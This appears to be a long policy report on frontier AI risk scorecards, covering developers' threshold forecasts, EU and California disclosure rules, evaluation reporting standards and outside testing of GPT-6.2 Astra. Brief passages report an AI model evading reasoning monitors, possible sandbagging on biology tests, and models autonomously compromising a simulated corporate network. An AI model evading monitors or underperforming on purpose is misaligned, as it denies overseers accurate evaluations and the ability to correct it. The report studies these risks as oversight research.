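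| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | November 2025: "in the near future" | 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution | 2 to 3 months |
| The same | 10 December 2025: each new model "could reach" it | The same | 57 days |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026: "cannot rule out" for Astra | 1 September 2026: Astra rated Critical | 25 days, for a model that already existed |

No warning in the table clearly failed, although some took more than one model to come true. GPT-5.2-Codex followed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and also stayed below High. OpenAI did not treat this as a failed warning, and its *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeats the earlier warning word for word. The warning was still technically correct because the "near future" has no end date.

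In April 2025, OpenAI tested its models on two simulated break-ins, and none could complete them without being given part of the solution. OpenAI expected models to do better at these tests. Three months later, ChatGPT agent still could not complete them without that help, even with hints, and its overall cyber results were comparable to o3's. The prediction would have failed if it had come with a three-month deadline.

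Astra is the closest case to a threshold reached without warning. OpenAI compared its August announcement to its June 2025 biology warning, but that warning was about future models, and by August OpenAI had already built the model in question. The announcement mentions no earlier warning that a model might reach Critical. OpenAI may have expected this internally, but if so, it did not tell outsiders.

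AI research may be another case, if METR was right that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold almost four months before the company announced it. At least one warning is still unresolved, because Google did not indicate when a model after Gemini 4 Argon might reach the three levels it named.

### Why three successes prove so little

The developer that makes the forecast also decides whether it came true. OpenAI warned that its models would reach High and then rated them High. There is no sign that it chose the ratings to make its forecasts look right, and a High rating brings burdens a company would rather avoid. But a developer that has already told the public to expect a rating, and has built the safeguards for it, has less reason to resist giving it.

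Precautionary ratings make this problem worse because they replace the predicted event with one that can happen more easily. OpenAI predicted that a model would be able to help novices, but the actual change was that OpenAI could no longer be confident that a model couldn't. If the tests become too easy to settle the question, a developer can lose that confidence long before a model can help novices, or even if no model ever can.

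The missing deadlines matter too, because when capabilities are rising quickly, almost any warning without a deadline comes true if readers wait long enough. Suppose a company knows nothing about its next models, and each month there is a 15% chance that one will lead it to announce a High rating. A warning that this will happen "in the near future" would have a 56% chance of coming true within five months, 86% within a year and 98% within two years.

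Vague probabilities cause a different difficulty. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If Anthropic's "substantial probability" meant 80%, and the event was that it would apply ASL-3 to its next top model, the score is 0.04, which is excellent. If it meant 30%, the score is 0.49, much worse than a coin flip. And if the event was that the model would actually require those safeguards, there was no score at all when Opus 4 came out, because Anthropic hadn't determined the answer.

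Developers can also reword a threshold after issuing a warning but before rating the model. OpenAI issued its first biology warning under the 2023 framework and rated ChatGPT agent under version 2. The two definitions of High are similar for novices, so the change probably made little difference, but a larger revision could make a correct forecast wrong or the reverse.

The warnings were still useful. They were meant to gain time, and preparing too early for a danger is usually a less serious mistake for a company than not preparing. OpenAI had put early versions of its biology safeguards on models such as o3 while those models were still below High, and used that experience to fix problems in its human review process. Outsiders benefited less. In February 2025, OpenAI encouraged others to prepare too, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. Laboratories and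 governments that acted on its advice had less than five months, which is a short time to change how pathogens are stored.

### Forecasts that others can score

Some forecasts about AI avoid most of these problems because they give a number and a date, and someone else measures the result. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked what the longest 80% time horizon of any model would be by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. The longest measured by 8 May was already 3.1 hours.

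For the median forecast to be right, the horizon's growth from that point would have to slow to about one doubling every five years. Even at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December, and at one every four months it would reach 12 hours. Some of the experts may have answered before they could see the May figure, but the forecast still looks much too low.

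Other forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated progress. In April 2025, METR found that o3 had exceeded METR's projection from past trends, though METR had changed its set of tasks, which makes the comparison less exact. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was also too low. The AI Futures Project, a research group, overestimated progress. It graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted.

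The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, as developers do, but this matters less when the predictions are specific. Readers who distrust the grade can redo it from the published numbers, which would be impossible if the predicted date were only "in the near future".

The easiest forecasts to score are often not the most important ones. The Institute's experts could predict the time horizon exactly and still not know when a model will reach a biology threshold, because a time horizon doesn't show whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. METR also added new tasks to its test in November, so even a numerical forecast needs to specify which version of the test will be used to score it.

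### What a developer would have to publish

Developers could add in a few lines most of what their warnings are missing. The table compares OpenAI's November 2025 cyber warning with a hypothetical version that readers could have scored.

| Part of the forecast | What OpenAI published | A version that readers could score |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Models cross the High threshold | (a) OpenAI releases a model that it treats as High; (b) a model is shown to meet the definition |
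| Deadline | "In the near future" | 28 February 2026 |
| Probability | "We expect" | 70% for (a), 40% for (b) |
| Definition | The current framework | The text of April 2025, even if OpenAI later revises it |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI for (a), an outside evaluator for (b) |

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have settled (a), giving a Brier score of 0.09. The score for (b) would have been 0.16 if no evaluator had found by the deadline that a model met the definition. Scoring the two events separately matters most, because it would show whether a company is good at predicting what its models can do or only how cautious it will be.

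Two scores are weak evidence of a developer's forecasting skill. A developer would need to make such forecasts regularly and for every risk area, including those where it thinks a threshold is far away. One forecast per quarter in each of three areas would give 12 results a year. Regular forecasts would also show when a model surprised its developer, which occasional warnings can't do. If OpenAI had been required in May 2026 to estimate the chance of a Critical cyber model by September, readers would now know whether Astra surprised the company.

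Developers could reasonably object that these forecasts would help their rivals, since a high probability reveals that a much stronger model is on the way. To avoid this, they could give the forecasts to an outside evaluator in confidence and publish them after the deadline. Outsiders would lose the early warning, but they could still judge the developer's accuracy and know how much to trust its public warnings.

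A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a developer expects its next model to be dangerous in biology and removes the relevant material from the training data, the model may stay below the threshold and the forecast will look wrong. The developer would therefore need to state its assumptions about training, such as that it will keep using the same kinds of data. If it changes its training plans because of the forecast, it can withdraw the forecast and explain why, so readers won't mistake an avoided danger for a forecasting error.

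## What must a report disclose, and do published reports disclose it?

European rules already require developers to make something close to the dated forecasts missing from their public warnings, but developers send these forecasts to a regulator. California's law mainly covers public disclosure, and it requires less. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results, but they don't have to publish the evidence a reader would need to check them. Companies still mostly decide how much of that evidence to publish, and researchers who compared published reports found large gaps.

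| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Go to the regulator; the public may see a short summary | Large developers publish a summary |
| Limits | The developer states its assumptions and when its argument would stop holding | No separate duty |
| Projections | Estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers, sent to the regulator | No duty |
| Who can check | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | The state's Attorney General |
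| Cost of a false statement | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What the European regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a term that covers much the same large-scale harms as a capability scorecard. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time they put the model on the market.

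This report contains the test results, with random samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

The developer's projections go in its framework, which it also sends to the AI Office. For the risks it divides into tiers, the developer estimates when its models will first exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions.

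The code requires developers to publish summaries of these documents only as far as that helps people assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers of ability in cybersecurity and three in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no date by which OpenAI expects to reach any of them. If OpenAI has given the AI Office its estimates, the public can't yet compare them with what happened.

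The legal document also covers more than OpenAI's scorecard. Its threshold for a systemic risk is about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the scorecard's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the scorecard doesn't rate. The second of its three tiers for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but it could use them to rate the monitor evasion it reported in GPT-6.2 Astra.

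A report can also go out of date. OpenAI says it will update a report if something, such as further training, materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It also says it will check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, with an exception if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a new top model would arrive well before the first six-month check. Customers may keep using the older model after that, though, and better tools could make it more dangerous.

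### What California requires in public

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawyers' descriptions of the required transparency report differ. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results as contents of the report. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* mentions only release dates, intended uses and restrictions.

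Much of the difference comes from the law's two levels of requirements. Every covered developer must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't separately require it to list the model's limitations. A developer can put all of this in its system card. The law doesn't set how long or detailed the summaries must be, so a company that wrote one sentence on each risk area might comply, even though nobody could judge its ratings from that.

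The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Mondaq advises companies to work out which uses count as deployment, because a limited preview could trigger the requirement. A model used only inside the company needs no public report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. The public therefore learns least about AI research, the area where a model can have its largest effects before anyone outside the company has used it.

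California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. In Europe, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum. California also exempts false statements, such as a mistaken rating, if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception is sensible, because companies would otherwise say as little as possible.

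The law forbids misleading statements as well as false ones, but it would be hard to prosecute a company for being vague. For example, Anthropic's public figure of "less than 2" for its research speed-up was accurate but vaguer than its private estimate, which was just below 2.

Someone also has to notice when a statement is false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Brookings is more hopeful, because yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports keep companies in regular contact with the state. But that contact helps only if officials can tell when a summary is wrong.

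*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, comes close to conceding ARI's point. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they know most about the risks, and government bodies then verify their claims. But more than a year after the law passed, California was better equipped to collect those claims than to check them. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it treats the proper level of detail in company frameworks as a choice the state still has to make.

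Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in its subject. One writer is now at Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives the confidential summaries, and one adviser is at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves.

### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows California's approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the Attorney General can seek fines for false statements or missing reports, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The announcement also promised a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which will assess large developers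 and publish an annual report. That office may matter more to readers of scorecards than the fines, since it could compare several companies' claims, but it doesn't necessarily mean developers will have to publish more of their test results or any projections.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could confirm that the developer ran the promised tests and showed the results to its safety group, and find nothing wrong even if those tests were too weak to support the rating.

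AEI defends laws of this kind by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to name particular tests in a statute, since models have outgrown them so quickly. It is a weaker reason not to set standards for reporting whichever tests a company uses, because readers will always need to know how many questions a test had and how people did on it.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

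In 2025, researchers proposed a reporting standard called STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). They consulted experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria in six groups. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

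| Group | What the report should state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, what result would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer | Whether a high score shows knowledge of facts or useful help with a weapon |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading works and how reliable it is | Whether a small gain is real or due to chance or lenient marking |
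| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools | Whether a low score reflects the model's limits, a refusal or a poor attempt |
| Performance | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | How much the score might change if someone repeated the test |
| Baseline | How people did, who they were and how they worked, or why another comparison is better | Whether a score of 60% is impressive |
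| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have disproved it, expected near-term performance, time for review, and any disagreements | Whether the tests could have changed the rating |

Even the simplest items in a report, such as the number of questions on a test, affect how to read a score. If a model gets 60% on a test with 33 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for a test with 1,000 questions. A rise from 60% to 70% could easily be chance on the shorter test but would be strong evidence of improvement on the longer one.

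The last group includes a prediction of near-term performance, which SB 53 does not require. It also includes falsification conditions, the standard's term for results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the developer would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests showed.

### Three reports against the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately before all three decided the final score. They gave each company a chance to object.

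Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and eight of those fully. These counts use the best treatment of each criterion found anywhere in the three reports, and no single report did as well. Disclosure about individual tests was much worse.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
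| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of laboratory biology questions | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model troubleshoots laboratory problems. Google reported the uncertainty in its score but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but not the uncertainty. At least one company published each of these details, so secrecy is unlikely to explain why others left them out.

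Google published no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added expert results from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is less precise because the people had taken a harder version of the test, but it is still far more informative than a comparison with last year's model.

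The choice of test format can hide progress, as it did in the o3 report. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. With five options, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right on the first version but only about a 3% chance on the second, so the harder version rewards partial knowledge and luck much less.

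OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made that recommendation, so it had not ignored the standard method. But OpenAI was already warning that its models were close to the High threshold in biology, and this test showed no sign of movement.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included sample questions, a full account of elicitation or concrete falsification conditions. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without giving an example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned something difficult.

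Some disclosures have improved. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 identifies the model version the testers used and reports that its chemists disagreed. Falsification conditions still seem to be a problem, since Mowshowitz had to ask in November 2026 what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.2.

STREAM's first version also doesn't cover trials with novices or expert panels like the one Anthropic mainly relied on for its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. A report could meet every STREAM criterion for its benchmarks and still disclose too little about the experts for readers to judge such a decision.

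The three companies in the comparison also disclosed much more than most others. A late-2025 survey of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that Meta mentioned biological and chemical tests of Llama 4 but disclosed no methods or rating. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai described no dangerous-capability tests in biology or hacking. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported any tests of their models' ability to do AI research.

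### Who ran the test, and could anyone repeat it?

A report can describe a test completely without disclosing the evaluators' relationship to the company. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that reports also state who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The scores don't measure how well the evaluators did their work.

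The reports averaged 1.25 on scope, 0.35 on access, and 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on the last item, including reports by METR and the British government's institute as well as by developers. OpenAI's o3-mini card was one of the 17, although it gave at least minimal information on every other item.

These omissions affect how much a reader should trust a reassuring result. An evaluator who had two days with a model that refused dangerous questions may find nothing because there was too little time to look. If the company also paid for the work and could veto the findings, a lack of reported problems is even weaker evidence of safety. METR's redacted report on Anthropic was better because it disclosed the terms of METR's work.

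In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces a published score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" refers to one difficulty level of one 500-question version of that test. The researchers applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

One study found that 96.5% of the results it examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

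Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, so the percentages don't directly describe dangerous-capability tests. They do show that a single published score is limited evidence, because independent measurements of the same thing often disagree, and nearly all scores have no second measurement to check them against.

### Google's 217 pages

Google's reports have become much longer. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an international summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. The card it later published was six pages long, and a policy expert quoted by Fortune called its safety information "meager". For Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. Google DeepMind says the safety reports contain its full results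 and the model cards summarise them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on several subjects that STREAM found neglected, including elicitation. The chapter on weapons covers the threats, outside testing, and whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose, then ends with a conclusion. Google also added new assessments, including one of how far AI has automated machine-learning research inside Google DeepMind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October, about two weeks after the company announced the model.

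Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the report frustrating. He thought it often focused on the wrong details, and he often could not tell what a score meant. The short card had this problem too. In it, Google wrote that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", so readers learn that Google approved the model but not what standard it had to meet.

He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others so that Argon always came out ahead. He found the clearest case in the tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

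A report can easily create apparent progress this way. Suppose older model A scored 60 on test 1 and 80 on test 2, older model B scored 80 and 60, and the new model scores 70 on both. A report that compares the new model with A on test 1 and with B on test 2 shows two 10-point gains. Comparing it with either older model on both tests would show a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss. STREAM's baseline criteria wouldn't reveal this, because they apply to each test separately. A report would also need to show every comparison model's score on every test.

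Switching comparisons matters most for the behavioural tests that Mowshowitz criticised. It is less damaging to Google's capability findings, because Google reported a significant increase in dangerous abilities, which a company trying to look good would have had a reason to understate.

Longer reports also take more time to read. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model cards and their supporting pages, which would take nearly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. When they tried to fit the most useful parts of each model card onto a trading card, they found that the companies had often run different tests. Even when two companies reported the same test, the test versions, tools or amounts of reasoning might have differed. Many scores were also so close to the maximum that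 small differences meant little.

Some companies had only just begun to publish. Campsie and colleagues describe the August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 as the first extensive one for any Grok model. For some developers, then, a short card is an improvement. Google's problem now is that a reader can finish 217 pages without learning what some of the numbers mean. A one-page table of tests, with human scores, uncertainty and results for the same earlier models on every test, would help more than another 50 pages.

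### Which omissions have a good reason?

Developers give three main reasons for holding back detail. A precise question about a pathogen, or a set of prompts that gets good answers to it, could help someone build a weapon. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. The methods that bring out a model's best performance can also be commercially valuable. Google similarly told Stanford researchers that detailed disclosure about training data could help attackers insert harmful material or extract private information, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

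These are serious reasons, but they cover only some of what is missing.

| Missing item | Reason that could apply | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Misuse, leaked tests | One question with the most sensitive parts removed |
| Full elicitation method | Misuse, trade secrets | An outline, with an outside reviewer's confirmation that the method was sound |
| Result that would have changed the rating | None of the three | An indicative list that the company can revise |
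| Human scores and uncertainty | None of the three | The figures |
| The same comparison models throughout | None of the three | A complete table of scores |
| How the company chose and paid evaluators | Trade secrets, for exact fees at most | Whether it paid them and who could change the findings |

Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published redacted sample questions from a biology test in 2024. A developer that publishes one question from a set of 33 reveals 3% of its test, and it can leave that question out of later scores.

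The case for secrecy is strongest for elicitation. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, but a full description could show people how to get dangerous help from the model. Under STREAM, when a developer withholds sensitive details, an independent reviewer can read the full version and publicly confirm that it meets the criterion. Readers then depend on the reviewer's competence and independence, which is better than having only the company's word.

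Developers have a different argument against publishing which results would change a rating. The tests are immature, so a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence rather than bind itself to a cutoff that could prove meaningless. But OpenAI's governance framework says the company sets, in advance, performance levels that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI could publish those levels without binding itself to them.

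SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This makes some omissions visible and leaves a full version that the state can ask for later. But the rule applies only to material the law requires, so a developer that never planned to publish its human baselines doesn't have to tell readers that they are missing.

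## What have outside evaluators been able to check?

Outside evaluators see some of the evidence that developers leave out of their reports. These evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits and companies that test models they didn't develop or review the reports on them. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's strongest models could take over a well-defended simulated network, which supports OpenAI's own rating. In biology, outside evaluators disagreed about whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on its predecessor. How much such findings add to a scorecard depends on what the evaluators could see and how long they had.

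### Four kinds of check

An evaluator can rerun the developer's tests, run its own tests before release, review the developer's reasoning from inside the company, or test the public model.

| Check | Access it needs | Scorecard errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the developer's tests | The same model version, questions, prompts, tools and grading rules | Lucky or selected runs, grading mistakes | A test that doesn't represent the danger |
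| Running its own tests before release | An early copy of the model, preferably without safeguards, and enough time | Abilities that the developer's tests overlooked, weak elicitation | Mistakes in how the developer got from scores to a rating |
| Reviewing the reasoning from inside | Internal results, documents and staff | Omitted evidence, overconfident conclusions | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
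| Testing the public model | An ordinary customer account | Safeguards that fail in use, abilities that emerge with better tools | Abilities that safeguards hide, models used only inside the company |

Outsiders need a lot of information to rerun a developer's test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can validate a reported result better if they know the developer's methods, such as whether it tested a specially trained variant. They also need lasting access to the same version of the model, which is hard to arrange when a developer replaces its best model every few weeks. Reuel and colleagues found that such checks are rare even for ordinary benchmarks.

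Outside evaluators can test a public model without permission, but the results can understate its ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work because OpenAI tightened their restrictions. In OpenAI's internal tests, the GPT-6.2 models were better at hacking than Astra, but a customer who compared the public versions might conclude that the ability had declined.

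### How much access is enough?

The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest three access levels (AL), based on how much of the model an evaluator can examine and how much the developer discloses about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
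| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator asks questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible answer | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internal activity and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

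If a model has a 10% chance of answering a dangerous question correctly, an evaluator who can ask it only 20 times has a 12% chance of never seeing the right answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the 10% probability directly, at least for short answers. White-box access also helps with sandbagging, because the evaluator can train the model on the task and see whether a hidden ability appears. More time and context can also correct overestimates of a model's abilities, by letting an evaluator discover that a faulty test produced an alarming result.

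Developers have reasons to limit this access. The probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that measures already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could deal with most of these risks.

An evaluator could have full access to a model and still know little about the company that built it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit provides. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier developers in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine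 the company as a whole. METR's investigation at Anthropic came close to this description, since METR interviewed staff and read internal documents.

Auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. So even a thorough audit today assumes that the company is somewhat honest. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to look closely at its recommendations, but evaluators have no obvious interest in exaggerating this limit on what audits can rule out.

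### GPT-6.2 Astra in biology

The outside evaluators don't seem to have disputed OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology and chemistry. Their results differ on how much more capable the model was than GPT-6 Astra, and therefore on how close it might be to Critical.

Mowshowitz summarises the results in the system card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, gives its own account in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

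| Evaluator | What the tests covered | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities relevant to the High threshold | Slightly worse than before |
| OpenAI | Abilities relevant to the Critical threshold | A small net gain |
| Sequitur Research | Carrying out laboratory work in a simulation | Large gains |
| SecureBio | Biology benchmarks | Some gains and some declines, with no step change |
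| Two leading experts | Thinking up biological threats | Weak overall |

The simplest explanation is that the tests measured different skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Sequitur's exercise. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design two rounds of checks on its first findings. A model could get better at this by planning and using tools more reliably, without learning any new biology.

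If that explanation is right, Sequitur's result matters more to the next rating than the flat scores do. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by using connected laboratory equipment to produce a dangerous agent by itself, and Sequitur tested the skills closest to that. A model could also reach Critical by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the two experts' result is relevant to that. Poor ideas would limit a model's help with a new threat, but they wouldn't stop it from producing a known pathogen. However, Sequitur's exercise was a simulation, and real cells and machines can fail in ways that a simulation leaves out.

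Chance may also account for some of the differences, because biology tests can be small. Turner describes one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an unpublished experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test is hard to contaminate because it uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. But with so few results, if a model judged 14 correctly, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a small decline from one model to the next would be little evidence of a real difference.

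The evaluators may also have tested different configurations. SecureBio received several, including one without biological safeguards and others with the full protection planned for release. All shared the same underlying model, but a configuration that refuses a question can score lower than one that answers it, so any comparison between evaluators has to identify the configuration as well as the model.

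Mowshowitz prefers sandbagging as an explanation and sees possible signs of it in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of AISI's work. This explanation requires the model to have held back more on OpenAI's tests than on Sequitur's. An evaluator with white-box access could check this by briefly training a copy of the model on OpenAI's tests and seeing whether its score rose sharply.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity

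OpenAI's own tests showed a large gain in hacking. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests used flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that were disclosed between June and August 2026. According to Mowshowitz, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

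These two outside findings are compatible, because a model can be among the best in the world without being better than its predecessor. AISI's most detailed published evidence comes from Zero Energy, the simulated company network that both Astra models solved. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, whose protections included software to detect attacks on individual computers.

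Each model started on an attacker's computer without login details for the company's systems. AISI told it to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research network and gave it no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which models had not done in any of AISI's earlier simulations.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
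|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | No success | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | No success | $429 | $168 |

The success rates can't show which Astra model is better. By the same reasoning that applies to a series of failures, 11 successes out of 11 imply a true success rate of at least 76%, and 12 out of 12 imply at least 78%. But GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that 15 of Irregular's hardest challenges remained unsolved and that no model could break into a fully protected target, so these challenges couldn't distinguish between the models either. GPT-6.2 Astra may simply be faster at attacks that GPT-6 Astra could already carry out.

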